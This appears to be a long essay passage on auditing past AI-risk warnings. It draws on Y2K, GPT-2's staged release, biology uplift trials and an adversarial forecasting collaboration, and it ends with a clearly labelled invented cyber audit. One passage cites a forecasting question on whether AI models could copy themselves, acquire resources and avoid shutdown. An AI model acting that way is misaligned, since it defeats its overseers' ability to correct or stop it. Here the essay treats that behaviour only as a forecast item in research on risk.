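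Developers have a partial defence because, as METR notes, they often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Companies released four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions, but a team of four spent more than a year on it. METR therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the faster tests still predict uplift. This would work only if developers could tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once people have downloaded a model.

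*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) defends the tests themselves on different grounds. A test of whether a model can spot errors planted in a published protocol may be an excellent measure of that skill, even if it can't show whether the model would help someone rescue a failed experiment. On this view, the fault lies in the conclusion drawn from the test, which developers could correct without running new tests. That is true of many reports, though a narrower conclusion will sometimes leave a developer with no evidence for its decision to release the model.

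In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a small trial of whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection listed the trial's limits, including that it covered one virus and involved no laboratory work. But it cited the small sample and one participant's extreme result as reasons to conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

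A small sample is a reason to doubt any conclusion, including a reassuring one. If ten novices use a model and none produces a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time. Comparing two AI models also can't show whether either one is more useful than a search engine. Reflection could have reported no clear difference between the models and added that the trial was too small to rule out uplift from either.

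## Grading warnings that led to precautions

When a developer tightens its safeguards after a worrying test and no attack follows, a sponsor who thinks AI companies exaggerate will call the warning a false alarm, while one who thinks they are complacent will call it a success. The lack of an attack supports neither view, because if the safeguards work perfectly, there will be no attack whether or not the danger was real.

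Weaker precautions make the outcome more informative. Suppose a real danger would certainly have caused harm without a precaution, and the precaution taken had a 50% chance of stopping it. A harmless outcome is then twice as likely if the danger was imaginary (100%) as if it was real (50%). Auditors therefore learn most from places where people took little or no precaution.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

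The auditor also has to ask whether acting on the warning was sensible at the time. Let p be the probability of harm if nobody acts, C the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L the cost of harm that nobody prevented, minus what preventing it would have cost. Acting has an expected waste of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected loss of pL. Acting is better when

p > C / (C + L).

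If a needless precaution counts as a loss of 1 and unprevented harm as a loss of 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This is the asymmetric loss described earlier, applied to a decision instead of a forecast. The rule assumes that the precaution always works. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 10%.

If a 5% chance of an attack is enough to justify precautions, most justified warnings near that threshold will not be followed by an attack. A team that puts the chance at 6% should act, although 94 times in 100 there would have been no attack anyway. With ten independent warnings at 6%, there is a 54% chance that no attack would follow any of them, even if everyone ignored them. A sponsor who counts the warnings that no attack followed will therefore find many "false alarms" in the record of a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right.

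### The year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Fearing the effects of this "Y2K bug", governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs. When 2000 arrived, there were only minor failures. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed to have been right and that hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

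Most of the people who later judged the Y2K repair effort had a stake in it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had held 35 hearings to promote repairs, and its report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), concluded that the repairs were justified. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who examined the effort in *The Y2K scare* (2005), had argued in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* complained that no government, private or academic body had investigated after the Senate did, although Quiggin's paper had made a start.

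Quiggin's main evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy, an industrial country, started preparing late. It appointed a coordinator only in late 1998, and Umpleby (2001) notes in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that the coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months. A British campaign body advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. According to Quiggin, Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. None of these places suffered serious disruption, and he concludes that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K bug was wasted.

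Italy had made more Y2K repairs than its government knew about. Umpleby reports that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities, apparently without anyone telling the government. Motorola paid for extra support for paging and radio networks there, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* (2000). Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, cites estimates that spending in 1999 per telephone line was $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Counting per telephone line roughly adjusts for how many computers a country had. On that measure, Italy took about half as much precaution as the United States.

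Bulgaria is a better test. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, put Bulgaria's spending at $2 on the same index, against $318 for Sweden. It found no significant differences in outcomes between early and late starters. The center's explanation was that countries that depended less on computers had less to repair, and that late starters could use other people's tools. The cost of repairing a line of business code had fallen from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that Bulgaria differed from Sweden in much more than its precautions.

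Quiggin asks why Australia shouldn't have waited too, if waiting cost so little. That is a good objection to Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the bug was harmless, because somebody had to develop the tools. Poor reporting makes the comparison even harder. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, attributed this to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* (2000).

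American small firms offer another comparison, because about 1.5 million of them had not prepared. Hoover (2000), in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*, reports that a government help center took about 40 calls on the first working day of the year, roughly as many as on the days before. If even 1% of the unprepared firms, or 15,000, had been unable to trade, the center would probably have received more calls. But call counts are a poor substitute for a survey, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) mentions a trucking firm that couldn't open any of its accounting records. Small firms also rarely ran the old mainframe programs that caused the original worry, so their experience is weak evidence about banks.

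Engineers got more direct evidence by setting clocks forward on unrepaired machines. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the bug, gives several examples. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. One American state deliberately left three computers unrepaired, and they stopped working on 1 January. People are more likely to retell tests that went badly, so a complete set of results is better evidence than these stories. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. About three of those had a fault, which is 0.4% of all the controllers tested.

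Tests also contradicted the most frightening forecast, which concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, testing pointed to a rate of 0.001%, so the forecast was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the tests measured how often the fault occurred.

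An auditor could grade the main claims about the bug as follows.

| Claim | Comparison | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrepaired systems would fail or give wrong results | Tests with clocks set forward, and faults that repairers missed | True |
| 2–3% of embedded chips would fail | Tests in late 1999 | Far too high |
| Countries that started late would suffer serious disruption | What happened in Italy, Russia and elsewhere | Too high |
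| Without repairs, failures would have spread through the whole economy | No country heavily dependent on computers went without repairs | Cannot be determined |

The third claim can be graded even though people dispute why the transition went smoothly, because the forecasters were predicting what would happen after whatever repairs those countries made. They misjudged either the repairs or the danger. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, said Pentagon analysts may have assumed the rest of the world did business the way Americans did.

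Whether the money was well spent is a separate question. The United States spent about $100 billion, which would have been worth it to remove a 5% chance of a $2 trillion loss. But it could have repaired some systems and left others alone. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body with no date-critical systems, remembers advice to check even its microwave ovens. He would have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed. The threshold rule applies to each repair separately, so it doesn't justify checking a microwave oven that would still work with the wrong date.

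The research firm IDC estimated that the United States spent $134 billion on Y2K and wasted $31 billion to $41 billion of it. That is 23% to 31%, a far smaller share than Quiggin considered wasted. Waiting for failures also works badly when nobody notices them. Thomas describes a date error in a program at nine British hospitals that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. The error was discovered when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

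The date of the decision matters too. Paying for chip repairs may have been right in 1998, when the expected failure rate was 2–3%, but probably wasn't in December 1999. Few managers had a reason to object to repairs. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended waiting would have been blamed for a failure, whereas those who recommended repairs could credit them if nothing went wrong.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

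In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) reported the full release, and critics of AI safety still repeat the description in its title.

OpenAI's stated concern about GPT-2 was misuse for spam and disinformation, not catastrophe. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes a staged release that left time to study the risks and benefits of each version. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the version it had just released changed its mind. This makes the precaution easier to audit, because OpenAI had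 said what would extend it.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This described the smaller versions, since the full model was only then being released, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. A sponsor could leave out both limits and quote the line as an admission of a false alarm.

The period after November 2019 is a better test, because anyone could then download the full model and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it. Nobody seems to have traced serious harm to it. If "too dangerous to share" means that releasing the model would do great damage, the claim now looks wrong. OpenAI's own claim, that misuse was possible and worth several months of study, is easier to defend. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI had found that text from larger models was harder to recognize as machine-written. Better models also soon appeared,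 so spammers had little reason to keep using GPT-2.

None of this shows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The closest comparison is with copies of GPT-2. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019. An auditor could look for misuse of any copies they published before November. The replications also suggest that the delay did little to stop skilled people, which makes the lack of apparent misuse in those months somewhat stronger evidence that the danger was small.

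OpenAI's delay did little harm. Suppose it cost other researchers the equivalent of $1 million, and misuse would have cost $49 million. Waiting was then justified if the chance of serious misuse was above 2%, so OpenAI could have been right to wait even if it thought serious misuse was very unlikely.

Publicity has its own drawbacks. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research. The value of such an example doesn't depend on whether GPT-2 was dangerous, so an auditor should grade it separately, by checking whether other developers followed the example. Etzioni's institute also released its own model, Grover, in stages.

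### Claims with a condition attached

Many warnings are conditional: unless somebody acts, harm will probably follow. If somebody does act, the absence of harm can't refute the warning.

Graders in the CIA's validity studies faced this problem in the 1950s, when they checked an estimate suggesting that Brazil would move further to the left. They found that it had stayed moderate, partly because of the army's influence and partly because the United States had decided to give it substantial economic aid. A 1961 review of ten years of estimates on India noted that some predictions may have been good when analysts made them, but that a sharp change in American policy after the estimate, or "perhaps even because of" it, then kept the predicted events from happening.

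This may well be true, but it was also convenient for agencies grading themselves. If an estimate counts as correct when the event happens and as heeded when it doesn't, the agency can never be wrong. An auditor can test the excuse by checking whether the estimate included the condition ("unless American aid increases") and whether officials had read it before they changed the policy. The auditor could also check whether similar countries that received no aid moved to the left. In Brazil, the army's influence might have been enough without the aid.

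For a warning about AI, the auditor should first write out the full claim, such as "without filters, this model would greatly increase online fraud", and then establish whether the developer added the filters, when, and how well they worked. The auditor can then look for cases where the filters were absent. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are often the best comparison because users can remove their safeguards. If a rival releases an equally capable model with open weights and fraud stays rare among its users, the filters probably weren't preventing much, and the warning was too strong. If fraud becomes common among them, the warning gains support.

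That comparison has weaknesses. An open model may arrive months later, after banks have had time to prepare, and its developer can't see what people do with it. Criminals may also prefer a different model for reasons unrelated to filters.

When no comparison exists, the auditor should grade the warning "cannot be determined". Suppose 100 warnings led to precautions. Comparisons support 15 of the warnings and contradict 25, and the other 60 have no comparison. A sponsor could truthfully announce that 62.5% of the gradable warnings (25 of 40) were false alarms. As with other undecidable predictions, the auditor should report the possible share of false alarms among all 100 warnings as a range, here 25% to 85%.

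### Whether AI safety researchers have cried wolf

In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf" problem, because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending and people were starting to discount the warnings. A defender of the advocates responded by asking on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and judged that none of the replies qualified.

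That search is weak evidence. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to the advocates, and the defender decided what counted. A wider search could have found Yudkowsky's youthful prediction of a nanotechnology disaster, described earlier. It concerned a different technology, but it gave a rough date for a catastrophe and came from a leading figure in AI safety.

The defender's better argument is that a call for regulation isn't a prediction. Critics often cite the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months, but the letter gave no date for a disaster. By the threshold rule, asking for a precaution implies only that the risk is above the threshold. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 999, the threshold is 0.1%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% should ask for the pause even though they expect no catastrophe.

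Like the defence of deliberately excessive forecasts, this reasoning can excuse almost anything unless auditors ask advocates what probability and costs they assumed at the time. Quiggin drew the related lesson from the year 2000 bug that doubt about a danger doesn't justify trying to reduce the risk to zero.

Advocates also can't claim that the pause worked, because developers didn't pause. The absence of a catastrophe since then is therefore some evidence about what happens without a pause. It counts against anyone who gave a 50% chance of catastrophe by now but, as with the forecasts for 2030 discussed earlier, hardly at all against anyone who gave 1%. Developers did add other safeguards, so it doesn't show what would have happened without any precautions.

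Proposals that name a level of danger are easier to check. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2-70B, an open-weights model above the lower limit, and no catastrophe followed. One harmless model doesn't refute The Future Society's claim, which was conditional on serious misalignment, though it would refute a claim that models of this size are generally catastrophic. The defender still agreed that the lower limit was a mistake. The defender couldn't confirm a separate accusation that the protest group StopAI had claimed every model above that limit risked human extinction.

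A broader version of the charge is that people have feared every new technology. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The defender found no credible prediction of that kind, though Victorian doctors did worry that train travel drove passengers mad. A longer list of old panics would still be flawed because it would contain only failures. Some entries would also be disputed. Sceptics cite the year 2000 bug as a panic, while *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* treats it as a success for AI researchers to learn from. The comparison with AI is limited, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, and nobody can do that with a future AI system.

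The deadlines for other warnings haven't passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than humans within five to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043. The defender accepted an earlier test, conceding that the charge would be fair if no AI able to disempower humanity appeared within about ten years. That commitment is useful but covers only capability. If such an AI appeared and did no harm, the defender could claim to have been right, and a sceptical sponsor could still call the warning a false alarm.

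## Fixing the rules before the results are known

Someone who decides what counts as a false alarm after reading the candidate predictions can reach almost any answer, even in good faith. Scientists face the same problem with their own data, and they have found ways to commit to their rules before they see a result. Sponsors and auditors can copy these methods, but all of them are harder to apply to past predictions because many of the outcomes are already public.

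### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers publish or deposit their methods and decision rules before they see the results. They name the main measure, the sample and the statistical test, and say what would count for or against their hypothesis. Hong and colleagues did this for their laboratory trial of AI and novices, so readers can tell the registered result from the pooled estimate that came later.

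Some journals accept "registered reports", where reviewers judge the study's plan and the journal promises to publish the study however it turns out. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis 96% of the time and the registered reports 44%. Fixed rules probably explain much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because many registered reports repeat earlier studies and researchers may choose to repeat the ones they doubt.

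*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) makes a similar before-and-after comparison in medicine, using 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Researchers found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when they had to register their main measure. Other things also changed in those years, including ordinary care, which may have left new treatments less room to improve on it.

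Registration does little unless someone compares the finished study with the plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their plans and found discrepancies that warranted a letter to the editor in 58 of them. A sponsor should therefore pay someone other than the auditor to list every departure from the plan. Some departures will be sensible, for instance if a data source has closed.

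In most of these studies, nobody knew the results when the researchers wrote the rules. But an auditor who writes rules in 2027 for grading forecasts about 2025 already knows much of what happened that year. An auditor who chooses to count company revenue as a measure of AI progress, for example, already knows that revenue beat the forecasts. The date on the document proves that the auditor wrote the rules before grading the forecasts, but not that the auditor wrote them without knowing the results.

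When outcomes are already known, an auditor can still recover some of the protection of fixing the rules in advance. People who don't follow AI, such as statisticians from another field, can draft the grading rules, and specialists can correct technical mistakes without seeing the sample. The auditor can also test the rules on a random fifth of the predictions, revise them, freeze them and grade the rest, reporting the two parts separately. The test will still show the auditor the rough direction of the errors. Full protection is possible only for predictions that haven't come due, so the auditor should also register rules for those and publish a supplement in a year or two.

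### Masked analysis

Physicists often hide the answer from themselves while they analyze data. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, for example, measured how fast the spin of a particle called the muon turns in a magnetic field. A result that disagreed with theory would have been exciting, so the team had a reason to prefer some corrections to others. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, which shifted every result by an unknown amount. The physicists settled their arguments about corrections without knowing whether a given choice moved the answer towards theory or away from it. They learned the frequency in 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was finished.

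An auditor can do something similar with a coin. Once the graders have finished, a third person tosses it and, if it lands tails, reverses the sign of every error before passing the data to the statistician. The statistician may find an average error of +20 but doesn't know whether the forecasts were 20 points too high or 20 points too low. The statistician's decisions, such as how to handle outliers and weights, can then favour the sponsor only by luck.

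Graders can't work this way because they have to look up what happened. A statistician who follows AI may also recognise a famous failed prediction and work out how the coin landed, so the data should omit names and use a common scale.

Physicists also test themselves with fake data. In 2010 a small group secretly added a false signal to the data from the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors, and their colleagues had drafted a paper about it before they learned it was fake. An audit's organiser can secretly add 20 invented predictions, with invented evidence, to the ones being graded. If ten are plainly too high and ten plainly too low, and the graders miss one of the high ones and six of the low ones, the organiser has found a bias before it affects the report.

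### The sponsor's sealed statement

The sponsor can commit itself too, by writing down its prior, the result it expects and the result that would change its mind before the audit starts. A third party holds this statement until the sponsor publishes it with the report, so that the auditor doesn't learn from it how far the report would have to go to please or annoy the sponsor.

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, observes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants in hearings and workshops on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but hardly ever say what belief they are starting from.

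Writing down the numbers also exposes a common inconsistency. Suppose a sponsor is 80% sure that warnings were exaggerated and thinks there is an 80% chance that the report will agree. It says it would be 95% sure after a report that agreed and 70% sure after one that didn't. On average, it then expects to end up

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

sure. But a sponsor who expects to be 90% sure after the audit ought to be 90% sure now. To make the average come out at 80%, its belief after a contrary report would have to fall to 20%:

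0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%.

A sponsor that can't imagine its confidence falling that far is expecting a favourable report to raise it by too much. It should either lower the 95% or admit that a contrary report is more likely than it said.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Opponents can also run a joint study, known as an adversarial collaboration, and agree in advance what its results would mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) combined this with preregistration. In two studies with 6,181 participants, it tested rival hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to revise their beliefs.

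The most thorough attempt to do this for AI is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject. The organisers expected each of them to give a chance above 10% of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

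The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other camp in which they had to summarise each other's views. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four.

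For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the forecast after a "no", since the probability-weighted average of the two forecasts must equal the participant's current belief, as in the sponsor's sealed statement. They discarded 13 answers, about 2%, because the numbers contradicted each other.

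The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the camps was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure its effect, the researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and picked the pair with the median effect. The report gives these two the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

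| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because both would become more worried but Yael much more so. The question is expected to narrow the gap between them only because both think "no" is more likely. Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. They calculate that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of about 1.2 points. The rounded figures in the table give 21.7, a reduction of about 1 point. By either calculation, the best question that 22 well-informed people could find in two months should remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

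Arithmetic explains part of this. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The sceptics could still have become much more worried, but to be consistent they had to consider that unlikely.

The two camps' forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI that spring, and only one clearly credited a better understanding of an argument.

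Each camp in the project could state the other's best arguments much as the other camp would, so simple misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The camps also agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest, and differed mainly about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

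A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary concluded more harshly that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, that is a very strong sign the argument isn't good enough. The point has some force, particularly since long chains of reasoning about the future are often wrong. But the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the other camp. Forecasters also earned their records mostly on questions that took less than two years to settle, and superforecasters turned out to have badly underestimated AI progress.

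### What the project teaches about binding rules

Open Philanthropy, which had spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, paid for the project. Its staff suggested participants for the concerned group and reading for the sceptics, and its researchers were to judge some of the questions. This involvement probably didn't produce the main finding, which was a stalemate, since a funder hoping to vindicate its worries would hardly have wanted one. But a sponsor with a known belief should not help choose one side's participants and also supply judges.

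Each camp trusted judges who shared its views. One question was whether researchers would find a solution, at least in theory, to the problem of making AI do what people intend, as judged by experts the concerned camp chose. A "yes" would have cut the concerned camp's median forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' median unchanged. The choice of judges may not fully explain this difference, because the sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments. For a question about AI regulation, the organisers planned a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each camp, which is a better model for an audit.

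The project also gives reasons to treat sealed statements cautiously. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several lowered them when policymakers began to take AI risk seriously. Answers also depended on how long participants had to think. One question concerned two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. A sponsor should spend at least an afternoon on its statement, and readers should treat the statement as a promise the sponsor may not keep.

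One of the questions can be used to check such promises. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including any of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. OpenAI's solution in September 2026 may already have been enough. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Under the project's rules, a panel decides whether AI supplied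 the key pieces, but the answer looks like a "yes".

Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The 22 participants had answered much the same question three years earlier. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% with such a solution and about 24% without one. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% with a solution and 0.10% without. By their own estimates, one of the most surprising achievements of 2026 should hardly have changed their minds. Someone could now ask them again to see whether it did.

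Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought they had learned when each side's theory holds. Opponents may also agree only on tests that don't matter much. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of the dispute.

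Participants in a retrospective audit only have to agree on how to grade predictions. They don't have to resolve or even narrow their disagreements about AI. Agreeing on the grading rules is much easier before anyone knows who the grades will help.

### An invented audit of cyber warnings

Suppose that in January 2027 a business association orders an audit of warnings about AI and cyberattacks. Its members have spent heavily on defences, and it believes the warnings published from 2023 to 2025 were exaggerated. The association, its audit and every number below are invented, so they are not evidence of how the real warnings turned out.

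The association first proposes the question "Why were the cyber warnings exaggerated?" The auditor replaces it with "Which dated predictions about AI and cyberattacks, published from 2023 to 2025 and due by the end of 2026, were too high, too low or about right, and which can't be judged?" The audit includes reassurances, such as a claim that AI would be no use to hackers before 2027, as well as warnings. The auditor grades capability and harm separately.

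The terms also limit which claims the association can use the verdict to support. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's project was whether AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and whether a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people. Even if both happened, the median forecast of catastrophe would hardly change in either camp, so the association may not cite a finding about cyber warnings as evidence about human extinction.

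**The sealed statement.** The association is 75% sure that predictions of harm leaned too high. It gives a 70% chance that the audit will report this, a 20% chance of no clear lean and a 10% chance of a lean in the other direction. After those results it would be 85%, 60% and 35% sure. The figures are consistent, because

0.7 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 35% = 75%.

The panel has two graders who expect to find exaggeration and two who expect to find complacency, so that it is not one-sided as Team B was. The chair, whom both sides accept, has published nothing on the subject and will settle disputes. A statistician will see only masked data. An outside fund holds the fee, and the contract requires publication whatever the result.

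To build the sampling frame, searchers from both camps collect 900 predictions from company reports, government assessments, surveys, newspapers and newsletters. Two people who don't know the outcomes remove 300 that are too vague to grade or have no suitable deadline, and publish the list. The auditor then randomly draws 100 predictions about capability and 100 about harm from the remaining 600, keeping the same mix of author types and of warnings and reassurances.

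A numerical forecast counts as about right if it is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the outcome. These limits are equally strict on overestimates and underestimates, since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. The more obvious rule, "within 25%", is stricter on overestimates. A forecast of 75 attacks when there were 100 would pass, but a forecast of 100 when there were 75 would fail because it is a third too high.

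For predictions that something would or wouldn't happen, graders check whether it had happened by the deadline. They may use reports from governments, insurers and firms that investigate attacks, if the reports give technical evidence about whether the attackers used AI. They grade a prediction "undecidable" if the evidence is contested, or if a precaution may have prevented the harm and no fair comparison exists.

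The auditor subtracts the number of predictions that were too low from the number that were too high. With 100 predictions, the difference is also the gap in percentage points. The auditor concludes that the predictions "leaned too high" or "leaned too low" only if the gap in that direction would exceed 30 points however the undecidable cases turned out. An undecidable warning can only have been right or too high, and an undecidable reassurance can only have been right or too low.

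The threshold is that large because many predictions depend on the same events. Suppose the 100 predictions fall into 40 independent groups of about equal size. Even if every prediction missed and errors in each direction were equally likely, a gap of more than 30 points would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

**The conclusions.** Before grading begins, both camps and the association sign a table of headlines.

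| Capability | Harm | Headline of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too high | Predictions leaned too high on both capability and harm |
| Too low | Too low | Predictions leaned too low on both capability and harm |
| Too low | Too high | Predictions underestimated what AI could do and overestimated the damage |
| Too high | Too low | Predictions overestimated what AI could do and underestimated the damage |
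| A lean | No clear lean | Predictions of capability leaned too high (or too low); no clear lean on harm |
| No clear lean | A lean | Predictions of harm leaned too high (or too low); no clear lean on capability |
| No clear lean | No clear lean | The audit found no clear lean in either direction |

If more than 40 of the 100 predictions on either subject are undecidable, the headline must say instead that there was too little evidence to judge that subject.

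### Running the rules on reversed data

Rules can look neutral and still favour one side. Before grading begins, the auditor can check for this by making up a set of results, applying the rules, then reversing every error and applying the rules again. A forecast of 80 attacks with an outcome of 40 becomes a forecast of 40 with an outcome of 80, and a warning of an attack that never came becomes a reassurance followed by an attack. If the rules are fair, a verdict of "too high" should change to "too low", and "no clear lean" should stay the same. This check was invented for illustration, and nobody seems to have tested how well it works in practice.

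Suppose the association's first draft had a stricter rule on evidence, under which an AI-assisted attack counts as having happened only if a government has publicly said so. That sounds like ordinary caution. The auditor invents 100 predictions of harm. Of these, 30 are clearly too high, 20 are clearly too low and 25 are about right. The other 25 warn of attacks that may have happened but that no government has attributed to AI.

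| Rule and data | Too high | Too low | About right | Undecidable | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft rule, original data | 55 | 20 | 25 | 0 | +35 | Too high |
| Draft rule, reversed data | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 | −10 | No clear lean |
| Final rule, original data | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | +10 to +35 | No clear lean |
| Final rule, reversed data | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 | −35 to −10 | No clear lean |

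The draft rule treats the 25 disputed attacks as not having happened, so 25 warnings count as too high in the original data and 25 reassurances count as correct in the reversed data. The verdict doesn't reverse when the data does, so the rule favours people who think the warnings were exaggerated. A rule that counted every rumoured attack would favour the other side, producing no clear lean in the original data and a lean of 35 points towards "too low" in the reversed data.

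The auditor should compare the sizes of the gaps as well as the verdicts. If the invented errors lean heavily in one direction, the verdict may reverse even under a biased rule, because the bias is too small to change it. The same bias could still change the verdict on real data.

The check can't detect bias in the sampling frame, because reversing the errors doesn't change which predictions were chosen. It will also flag rules that treat the two directions differently for a good reason. A sponsor that wants to count a missed danger as worse than a false alarm can say so openly and publish the result with and without the extra weight.

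### The invented report

The graders then apply the final rules to the real sample, and the chair settles their disputes. A colleague tosses a coin and passes the errors to the statistician, who finishes the analysis before learning the result of the toss.

| | Too high | Too low | About right | Undecidable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 56 | 26 | 8 | −50 to −42 |
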